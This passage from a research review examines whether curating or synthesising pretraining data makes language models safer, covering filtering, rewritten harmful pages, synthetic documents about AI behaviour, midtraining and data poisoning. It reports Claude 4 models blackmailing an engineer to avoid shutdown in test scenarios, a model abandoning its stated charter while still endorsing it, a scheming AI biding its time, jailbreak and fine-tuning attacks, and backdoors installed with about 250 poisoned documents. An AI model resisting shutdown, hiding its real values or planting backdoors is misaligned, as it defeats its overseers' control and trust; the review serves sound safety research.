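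The models' small size is a more serious concern. Both models Maini and colleagues compared scored about 27% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. They could hardly have given useful help with a crime, so their attack success rates mostly measure how often they tried to comply. A much larger model might also recognise a harmful request without having read similar ones. If it has learned what a poison does and that people generally don't want to die, it has most of what it needs to infer that a question about poisoning a neighbour is harmful. Models that score near chance on MMLU can't be expected to make that inference.

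The filter probably also removed a lot of harmless text. Maini and colleagues gave each document the higher of two classifiers' scores, because they preferred false alarms to missed cases. One page they chose to rewrite was a short caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. The caption states what the photograph shows and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. It is text about harm, of a kind that a history teacher would want pupils to read. Safe-only training presumably left it out along with the abusive text.

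The safe-only results are evidence against a corpus that never mentions harm, but they provide very little evidence about one that discusses it sensibly. This matters for a commissioned corpus because its writers could describe cruelty and fraud without encouraging either.

The post-training data in both experiments included two collections of harmful requests, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so even the safe-only models had been trained on many of these before the final tests. If their original corpus had left them less able to recognise or refuse harm, the usual post-training didn't correct it. But the difference was only five percentage points, apparently between one model of each kind, so another pair of training runs might not reproduce it.

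Both teams used the same automatic judge, from a safety test called HarmBench, to decide which attacks had succeeded. Li and colleagues' toxicity detector rates offensive language, so it would give a good score to polite instructions for fraud.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' post-trained models, one standard and one filtered, using different attacks and a different judge from Maini's team. GPT-4o judged whether the models tried to comply and how well they succeeded. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the standard one. It was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

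On fine-tuning, the two teams found small differences in opposite directions, so filtering probably has little effect there at this size. The weakness to few-shot attacks looks more substantial. However, the experiments cover a narrow range of models, all with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the same would hold for the largest ones.

### Harmful output without harmful examples

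The case for a harmless corpus rests on the idea that a model is unlikely to produce what it has never seen. Researchers have tested this most directly with image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share that a classifier had rated unsafe. They requested 10,000 pictures from each version, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 designed to produce violence, nudity and other unsafe content.

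| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering unsafe pictures out of the training set clearly helped, without measurably affecting picture quality. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the pictures were unsafe, whatever the model had trained on. But with hostile prompts, even a model trained on no unsafe pictures produced one about a sixth of the time.

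Harmful pictures that slipped through the filter explain little of this. When the team removed every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%, and it rose to 23.1% when they trained on real photographs and other web images instead of computer-generated ones. Some of the remaining problem came from the text encoder, a separately trained network that interprets the prompt. Replacing it with one designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that most of the rest comes from the generator's ability to combine harmless things, such as a person, a knife and a red puddle, into a harmful picture, such as a stabbing.

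These image models had no safety training after pretraining, so the closest comparison is with Li and colleagues' language models before steering, which also produced more toxic output when trained on more toxic material. The two studies therefore agree about raw models, and the dispute over filtering is about what happens during later training. The image results are discouraging on that point too. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised its rate by 8.7 percentage points, the largest increase for any model trained on that many pictures.

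Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of 1 million and a set of nearly 8 million. The model trained on the smaller set produced more unsafe pictures, 26.2% against 20.6%. With the same amount of training, the result depended on the share of unsafe pictures rather than their number. If language models behave similarly, a few hundred bad documents in a small corpus could do as much damage as many thousands in a large one.

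*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with text. The researchers invented a world of drugs and effects and trained models with 135 million parameters on descriptions of it. The models were supposed to say what a drug does, including its side effects, but refuse to name a drug that would cause a particular injury. The researchers filtered out every sentence that led from an injury to a drug, but kept sentences that led from a drug to its effects, the kind found in any medical reference book.

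After post-training, the filtered model refused direct requests. But when testers wrote the first word or marker of its answer, it named a harmful drug in up to 30.6% of cases, and after benign fine-tuning the rate was 43.2%. It had learned to reverse the facts in its training data, going from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The invented world's regular structure probably makes this reversal easier than it would be in real medicine, so the exact rates don't mean much. The trade-off between safety and useful knowledge is still realistic, because a doctor needs to know which drugs stop the heart.

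### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

Rathi and Radford found a case where filtering made refusals easier to teach. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models, some of which had trained without medical text, to refuse common medical questions and answer other requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions.

The model pretrained on text with every medical token replaced by a blank did best. It refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other requests. The model made by filtering out whole documents did much worse. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it hadn't learned which requests to refuse.

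Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. A model that has never trained on words like "catheter" can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words, without understanding anything about medicine. But most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so to recognise toxic text the model has to understand how the words are being used.

Simple classifiers using the filtered models' activations did poorly at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. They could still tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as classifiers using the unfiltered model's activations.

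So a model can learn to refuse all questions about a subject missing from its training data, but not to tell which of those questions are dangerous. If its developers had left out chemistry, it might refuse both a would-be poisoner and a parent who asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. That would be acceptable in some applications, and better than making up answers, as LittleLearner often did when asked about physics missing from its training data.

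A commissioned corpus might suit this kind of refusal well, because its writers could avoid a subject's vocabulary altogether. The poor result for document filtering suggests they would have to be thorough. The medical words left in other documents probably made the vocabulary familiar to the model without teaching it what the words meant.

### Is the difference between knowledge and propensity?

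Filtering left models durably ignorant of some biology but did little to make them polite or law-abiding. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is because models learn knowledge and propensities from different parts of a corpus. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise, so a model can get it only from the few documents that explain it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with any request, doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost any text, even after the worst examples are removed.

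Their tests of post-training safeguards fit this explanation. Circuit breaking had quickly failed against attempts to restore biological knowledge, but it worked well against attempts to make Maini and colleagues' models comply with harmful requests. This is what we would expect if it is better to keep knowledge out of the corpus and deal with propensities later.

O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, which has had little direct testing. The evidence for its two halves comes from experiments that differ in almost everything else, including model size, filters and attacks. A proper test would filter a body of knowledge from one copy of a corpus and a propensity from another, remove the same share of text from each, and attack the resulting models in the same ways.

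The claim about propensities would be wrong if a large model trained on a corpus without toxic text stayed less toxic than one trained on unfiltered text, after both had the same post-training and a round of benign fine-tuning. To be convincing, the experiment would have to keep text that merely discusses harm, because leaving out such text is the main weakness of the safe-only studies.

The half about knowledge would be seriously weakened if models could easily recover a missing subject from permitted material, and there are already some signs that they can. Non-viral training data partly restored the missing ability in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, and the models in *Beyond Safe Data* worked out forbidden facts by reversing permitted ones. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter had removed only one way of phrasing the knowledge and left the knowledge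 itself in the corpus. When the team removed the harmful effects themselves, the attacks stopped working.

A better dividing line might be whether a model can use its training text to reconstruct what was left out. Most propensities are easy to reconstruct, since rude sentences, for example, consist of ordinary words. Some kinds of knowledge are too, as LittleLearner's partial success with Grade 6 and 7 mathematics suggests. A virus's genetic sequence or the details of an unpublished procedure would be much harder to reconstruct.

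The two explanations usually predict the same thing, but researchers could separate them by filtering out knowledge that follows from the rest of the corpus, such as the next year of school mathematics, and a propensity that relies on unusual material, such as using the coded slang of an extremist group. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the filter should work on the mathematics and fail on the slang. If the filter's success instead depends on whether a model can infer what was removed, the results should be reversed, and filtering would protect less as models got better at inference.

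## Can harmful subjects be taught safely by writing about them on purpose?

A developer could keep harmful subjects in a corpus but change how the corpus treats them, instead of leaving them out. Maini and colleagues tried this in the same experiment as their disappointing safe-only model. In their full recipe, Safety Pretraining, a language model rewrites the harmful pages.

### Turning harmful pages into lessons

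GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and gave a short reason for each score. The team used these scores to train and choose cheaper classifiers for the rest of the corpus. One candidate, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article had joked about the sun. The team chose other models for the scoring but used this Llama model for the rewriting.

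The Llama model rewrote each page that scored 1 to 3 using one of twelve prompts, which specified formats such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The rewrite had to keep the facts, explain why the material was sensitive, and contain only sentences that were safe even when read alone.

Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The team often replaced the speakers' labels with names or roles, such as student and teacher. The Llama model then turned these dialogues into short articles of "moral education" that explain what is wrong with the behaviour.

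The caption of the lynching postcard shows how rewriting can change a page so that it no longer reads like a souvenir. In the new version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard that "showed some people hanging from trees". The parent explains that these were lynchings, "a very painful part of our history", and connects them with racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

But the part of the dialogue that Maini and colleagues printed leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims. It also omits that such postcards were popular, which is probably the most instructive fact in the caption. It adds trees, which is an error because the mob in Duluth used a lamp post. The unprinted rest of the conversation may restore some of the missing facts. Even so, a competent writer of school history books would have done better, and there are over 100 billion tokens of such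 rewriting, too many for anyone to check by hand.

The team also inserted a special token at random positions in harmful pages to warn that the content may be unsafe. The token made up about 5% of each page's length. Harmless pages never contain it, so the model learns to predict the token when a text turns harmful.

Developers can use that expectation in decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. The team's version keeps several possible continuations at once. After each new token, it checks the probability the model assigns to the marker coming next, discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest, and continues with the most probable of the rest. This method uses the model's predictions to detect harm, which works only because the model was trained on marked harmful text.

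### Benign fine-tuning as a test

Maini and colleagues judged each addition by the same test as the safe-only model, the attack success rate after further training on school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Harmless pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |
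| The same, plus warning markers and the special decoding | 8.3% |

The 23.0% is slightly uncertain. Maini and colleagues gave that figure in two charts in April 2025 but wrote 20.0% in the text. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives only the overall change, from 38.8% to 8.4%. The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points and moral education by 2.1, or 5.1 if 20.0% is correct. The markers and decoding together lowered it more than either of these, although Maini and colleagues wrote in the April text that moral education brought the largest improvement.

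The rates at each stage of training give a more sober picture than the final column alone.

| Model | After pretraining | After post-training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same, with markers and the special decoding | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues call the rise after mathematics training marginal for their safety-pretrained models, which is hard to reconcile with an increase from 0.7% to 23.0%. In all three rows, mathematics training undid most of the effect of post-training, returning the model 70–90% of the way to where it had been after pretraining. The deliberately written text made the model safer before post-training, so it remained safer after losing most of that effect, but it didn't make the later safety training much more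 durable. The benefit is still valuable because a developer can't control what customers do to a model.

Like steering, the special decoding offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, because they can leave it out. The markers also had to be in the pretraining text. When the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

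The recipe had little measurable effect on capability. Across nine tests, the model trained with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.8% for the model with ordinary pretraining. But these are the same weak models whose MMLU scores were close to chance.

The evidence is less clear on whether the recipe made the model refuse too much. On 300 harmless requests about touchy subjects, the safety-pretrained model was no less helpful than the ordinary one, yet the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals. The special decoding may explain the increase, since Sam and colleagues later found that it slightly raised refusals of harmless requests in models trained on marked text from early on.

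### When should the text enter the corpus?

Sam and colleagues used the same materials but varied when they introduced them during a 600-billion-token training run. They trained some models on the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, and others on only harmless pages for the first 20% or 60% of the run.

The best time to introduce the new text depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the text was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training, and 20% worked best after mathematics training. With the decoding that avoids the marker, starting at the beginning was generally better.

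This is probably because the special decoding relies on the probability the model gives the marker. That probability is only useful if the model has learned which texts attract the marker, and a model that reads marked text for the whole run gets more practice at this. Sam and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the models' activations. Simple classifiers separated harmful from harmless text more accurately when they used activations from models that had started early, especially when the text contained markers.

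Ordinary sampling doesn't use the marker, so the model's general habits matter more. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model forms more robust habits if it already knows something about language and the world, while one that starts too early may learn shallow cues. The special decoding also didn't fit the simple pattern when tested against GCG, the automatic search for strings that break a model's safeguards. It worked best there in models that had started at 20% or 60%.

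Starting earlier also means more deliberate text in total, so the experiment varies two things at once. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this text didn't consistently make models safer. That is a fair answer for ordinary sampling, where the middle start times did best, but not for the special decoding, where an early start and more text would be expected to have the same effect. Sam and colleagues also seem to have pretrained only one model for each start time and set of materials, and to have taken their error bars from repeated sampling.

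Starting later did not improve capability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for a start at 20% and 35.6% for a start at 60%. A company that runs its own model might therefore start immediately and use the special decoding, while one that releases its weights would do better to plan for ordinary sampling and start a little later.

### Where the idea came from

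An earlier paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), used similar markers. It labelled passages of pretraining text as good or bad using automatic scores, kept both kinds, and had the model generate text by continuing from the "good" label. In models of around 100 million parameters, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning the model after pretraining.

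Over the next two years, the idea developed mainly in essays. In January 2024, Roger Dearnaley suggested writing fiction in which well-behaved AI systems serve as role models. In May, Beren Millidge's *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* pointed out that developers who generate text on the scale of a pretraining corpus could use it to shape a model's values. In September, Antonio Clarke's *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* proposed steering a model's behaviour by curating its pretraining data. None of these essays could cite a test on a large model.

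### Text about how AI systems behave

The role-model idea is based on a worry that base models learn bad examples of AI behavior from the web. They are trained on descriptions of murderous computers in films and deceptive models in research papers, and they may imitate these examples when post-trained to act as AI assistants. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers and users.

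Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems behaving well.

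The tests consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The team then had six other language models write research papers, news reports, film plots and other documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The team left the 1,503 questions based on textbooks out of this step to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

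| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the web-trained model's 45% is poor evidence that the web teaches models to misbehave, although removing the discussion of AI did improve the score. The 9% is much more striking, and the improvement also held on questions without matching documents, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions from similar sources, and a model trained on millions of stories about virtuous AI might learn what the virtuous option sounds like.

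All four models then went through the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the web-trained model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. This comparison somewhat overstates the documents' benefit, because the post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, not deception or power-seeking, and so never directly taught the web-trained model the behavior the test measured. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

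The model trained with extra stories of misbehaving AI was less misaligned after post-training than the web-trained one. Similarly, the models trained on 4chan became easier to make polite. The result also lends some support to Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project's argument in *We Aren't Worried About Misalignment as Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2025) that bad examples were not a serious concern. On this evidence, good examples seem to matter more than bad ones.

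### The cost and limits of these documents

A developer can add the documents late in training. Tice and colleagues took the web-trained model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Adding the documents late took less than a tenth as much synthetic text and did not require repeating the main training run.

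Late insertion also reduced capability less. Training on the documents throughout lowered the average score on seven tests from 49% to 45%, while late insertion lowered it to 47%. Tice and colleagues describe these losses as minimal, but the model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 percentage points on each of ARC-Easy and PIQA, which a developer would notice. There was only one training run of each kind, so part of the loss may be chance.

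Tice and colleagues acknowledge the work's limits. Choosing between two described actions is much simpler than running a company's email system for a week, which models of this size can't do. The post-training used no reinforcement learning. The improvement survived further training on harmless data, but the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more generally.

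Larger models may respond more strongly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes late training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents about compassion. It predicts substantially larger effects in leading models but does not demonstrate them.

### Anthropic's training on a character description

Anthropic has tried the approach on its commercial models. It begins with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long account of the values and behaviour the company wants. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report the results of training models on documents generated from the constitution.

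Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix a failure seen in fictional test scenarios, where Claude 4 models acting as autonomous agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had covered too few situations of this kind, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

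Researchers generated 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with the constitution, none of it aimed at blackmail or similar tests, and trained a base model on it before ordinary chat training. Misbehaviour fell significantly. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

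Kutasov and colleagues wrote 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Training on these chats reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as low as training on 85 million tokens of near copies of the test scenarios. The result depended heavily on the quality of the writing. When the team skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

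Documents taught the model what the constitution contains better than chats did. Anthropic therefore uses documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning together. Its results don't suggest that pretraining text could replace the other two.

### What happens when later training disagrees

The most thorough criticism comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining, usually on better or more specialised text. The researchers invented the job of a dispatcher who chooses crews for trading voyages. Using models of up to 110 billion parameters, they trained some on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

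The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles disagreed, a model previously trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time. So far, the documents had worked as intended by determining how the models generalized from ambiguous training.

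But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those examples came to between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so they outweighed a body of text thousands of times larger. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who relied on asking it about its values would not have noticed the change.

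The documents were also weak where developers would most want them to work, on rules the models had not been fine-tuned to follow. The team fine-tuned models on examples of five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two, which appeared only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were even smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

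Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. In one model, the documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the profitable crew.

Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits last through reinforcement learning, probably because its later training encouraged the same behavior as its documents. Consistent with this, Baines and colleagues found that documents and post-training reinforce each other when they agree, and they acknowledge that companies' methods may differ from theirs. The invented charter is also a harsh test because nothing else in the model's corpus supports it, whereas most human literature offers some support for honesty. Still, real post-training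 uses a great many examples and rewards, and probably at least 2% of them encourage a model to cut corners.

Expert opinion is more favourable than these results seem to justify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes recent research as showing that pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. There is decent evidence for the claim about capabilities. Baines and colleagues seem closer to the truth about propensities. They concluded that the public evidence doesn't show that midtraining solves the central problems of aligning powerful systems.

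A more philosophical objection is that a story about a well-behaved AI could also describe an AI that is biding its time. The two behave identically until the schemer gets its chance, so training on such stories might make either kind of model more likely. Defenders reply that writers can show the AI behaving well for decades and passing up many opportunities to seize power, which would make it increasingly hard to believe that it is only waiting. This reply works against a crude schemer but is less convincing against one that acts only when it is sure nobody is testing it. No experiment so far has involved a model capable of that.

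### How much of the corpus has to be deliberate?

In these experiments, researchers added deliberately written text to a much larger body of web text, or used it to further train a model already trained on web text. None of them wrote a whole corpus this way. The amounts differ enormously, and the table lists each one with what it would cost to have people write that much at the Britannica price.

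| Experiment | Deliberate text | Share of all pretraining text | Cost at the Britannica price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, rewritten pages | Over 100 billion tokens | About a sixth, if the model read it all once | $60 billion |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 1% | $3.3 billion |
| Tice and colleagues, at the end | 500 million tokens | 0.1% | $300 million |
| Kutasov and colleagues, stories only | 14 million tokens | About a millionth | $8.4 million |

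The sixth share assumes the 600-billion-token run listed on the model's download page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. The last share assumes that Claude's corpus is about 15 trillion tokens, which is at the low end for recent open-weight models. The rows come from different models and tests, so they don't show that 14 million tokens can be as effective as 100 billion. Documents that are a small share of the whole corpus can also be a large share of one part of training. In the late version of the experiment by Tice and colleagues, synthetic documents made up half of the last billion tokens.

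Even with those reservations, the lower rows suggest that a company with a frontier budget could easily pay for 14 million tokens of good stories, and perhaps for 500 million tokens of documents. The smallest human contribution so far is a set of principles for models to elaborate on. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the constitution at over 35,000 tokens, which would cost about $21,000 at the same price. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the constitution's contributors, so people didn't write all of it.

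All the documents and stories in the table are synthetic. Human writers might produce more varied and convincing ones, as the lamp post suggests, but nobody has compared the two. The comparison would be worth making, given how much Claude's revisions improved the advice conversations.

Most of the remaining text can apparently stay as it is, at least when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues got about the same result from documents about well-behaved AI whether or not they filtered out ordinary discussion of AI. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding short comments to existing text at regular intervals, each assessing whether the preceding passage is safe. Li and colleagues found that these comments made models with 1.7 billion parameters better at recognising unsafe text and harder to attack through both prompts and fine-tuning.

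Maini and colleagues added refusals and moral education to a corpus whose harmful pages they had already removed or rewritten, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same additions would have worked with the original pages left in and unmarked.

Rewriting doesn't remove dangerous knowledge, because it aims to preserve the facts. A dialogue about why nobody should culture a particular virus still teaches virology if it explains how to culture it. Developers who want a model to be ignorant of a subject have to keep explanations of it out of the training data, however responsibly they are written.

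## Does a smaller corpus let developers know what a model was taught?

Developers who choose a corpus for safety need to check that it teaches what they intended. They mostly can't do this with web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes current training datasets as too large for people to scrutinise. Developers could read a small corpus, correct its mistakes and train again. Retraining would be affordable, at least for small models like HRM-Text, which cost about $1,500 to train.

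### How long it takes to read a corpus

At 250 words a minute, a person reads 15,000 words an hour, or 30 million words (40 million tokens) in a working year of 2,000 hours. The table uses assumed costs of $100,000 a year for a human reader, the same as for the writers in the earlier estimates, and $1 per million tokens read by a model.

| Corpus | Person-years to read it once | Cost of human readers | Cost of a model reading it |
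|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 25 | $2.5 million | $1,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | $250 million | $100,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 250,000 | $25 billion | $10 million |

Writing a billion tokens to the standard of the *Britannica* would cost $600 million. Reading them would cost less than half a percent of that, so anyone who could afford the corpus could also pay people to read it several times. A very large company could just about afford to have people read 100 billion tokens, but nobody is going to pay for people to read ten trillion.

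These figures are too low for a proper check, because verifying a fact takes much longer than reading it. If the work is split among 25 people who each read 4% of the corpus, none of them will notice that documents in different shares contradict each other, or that the whole collection leans one way.

Reviewers could instead read a random sample, which would probably reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If they read *n* documents and find no examples of a fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of all the documents have it. After 3,000 clean documents, that limit is 0.1%, whatever the size of the corpus. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there could still be up to about 1,000 faulty documents in a billion-token corpus, and 10 million in a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

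Models can process an entire corpus, and do so again whenever the rules change, but they make many mistakes, like the safety classifier whose "severe" rating was right only 2.7% of the time. Models are also already used to choose which web pages to collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Craw4LLM, which achieved over 95% of the performance of ideal selection while fetching 21% of the pages, though nobody reads the pages it skips.

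### Filtering the same corpus again and again

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes having each model check its own training text. The developer writes a "constitution" that sets out what content is acceptable, and trains a model on the corpus. The model scores every document against the constitution, and the developer removes those that score badly. The developer then trains a new model on what is left and repeats the process:

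*C*ₙ₊₁ = { *d* in *C*ₙ : score(*M*ₙ, *d*, φ) < τ }

*C*ₙ is the corpus in round *n*, *M*ₙ is the model trained on it, φ is the constitution, and τ is the score at which a document is deleted. An extension would train the model on doubtful documents less often instead of deleting them.

Young proves that this process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. The model trained on the final corpus rates every document in it as acceptable.

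This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A filter that deleted every document would also settle, on an empty corpus. Young's upper limit on the number of rounds is the number of documents, so a billion-token corpus could require a million training runs. Even that limit holds only if training on the same text always produces a model that makes the same judgments. Young also says that the result is self-consistency, not alignment with human values, so a bad constitution would produce a bad corpus.

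The paper also argues that harmful text would disappear quickly. If each round removes a fraction *p* of the harmful text that remains, then (1 − *p*)ⁿ of it is left after *n* rounds. If *p* is one half, five rounds would leave about 3%. Young considers this a modest assumption, though a filter that applies the same rule twice removes nothing the second time. Each new model would have to catch harmful text that the previous one missed, but the research on toxicity suggests that models trained on cleaner text get worse at recognising it.

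Young answers that harmful text would stand out as unusual to a model trained on clean text. That may work for whole subjects, since Rathi and Radford's models could still tell medical from non-medical text after being trained without medical text. It seems less likely to work for abuse, which mostly uses ordinary words. A filter that looks for unusual text might also remove dialect and experimental poetry.

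Young's formula for how much useful text would survive is wrong as stated. It is

*K* ≥ 1 − *S* · |*B*|/|*U*|

where *S* is the share of harmful documents removed, *K* is the share of useful documents kept, |*U*| is the number of useful documents, and |*B*| is the number that are both useful and harmful. An empty corpus has *S* = 1 and *K* = 0, yet the formula promises that some useful documents remain unless all of them are also harmful. It leaves out harmless documents that a filter removes by mistake, and real filters remove many.

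Young ran no experiments but asked researchers with more computing power to try five to ten rounds on a medium-sized model. No one seems to have published such a test since. The nearest precedent Young mentions is Meta's reported use of Llama 2 to filter the training text for Llama 3, which was a single round. Trying more rounds would take less computing power with a small corpus. Even if the later rounds removed little, human reviewers could learn where the constitution is unclear from the documents that successive models judged differently.

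### A few planted documents

Sampling is a poor defence against data poisoning, in which someone deliberately hides documents in a corpus. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

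A large corpus therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting poisoned documents. A small corpus isn't obviously harder to poison, since an attacker would need about the same number of documents, or possibly fewer. (The smallest corpus in the experiments had 6 billion tokens.) But reviewers have a better chance of finding the planted documents in a small corpus. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 250, they would have to read a random 1.2% of the corpus. That would take about four person-months for a corpus of a billion tokens, but 3,000 person-years for one of ten trillion. The calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise a planted document when they saw it, which is easy if it's gibberish but not if it's a false claim in good prose.

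Paying people to write the text also keeps attackers from planting material through the open web, but the developer then has to trust thousands of contributors. Souly and colleagues raise the same concern about outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

They didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. Graf and colleagues have since studied a different kind of poison, text that favours one company over another. They estimate that text planted on web pages would get through ordinary collection and filtering often enough to matter. Instruction tuning on clean data then weakened its effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

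They found that when a model rewrote the poisoned pages, the strange-looking kinds of poison disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. A synthetic corpus of rewritten web pages could therefore contain the same false claims in cleaner prose, without the clues that might have made a reader suspicious.

Test scores won't necessarily reveal a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage by how much worse models became at predicting clean text. This damage grew roughly as *C*ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the share of the text that is corrupted and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. A backdoor, however, seems to depend on the number of bad documents rather than their share of the text, so a few hundred could install one without noticeably lowering the model's scores. The exponent *a* also changed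 with the model's size and the length of training, so a developer can't measure it once and apply it to the next model.

### Traits that readers can't see

A reader could detect the poison in a poisoned document, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits.

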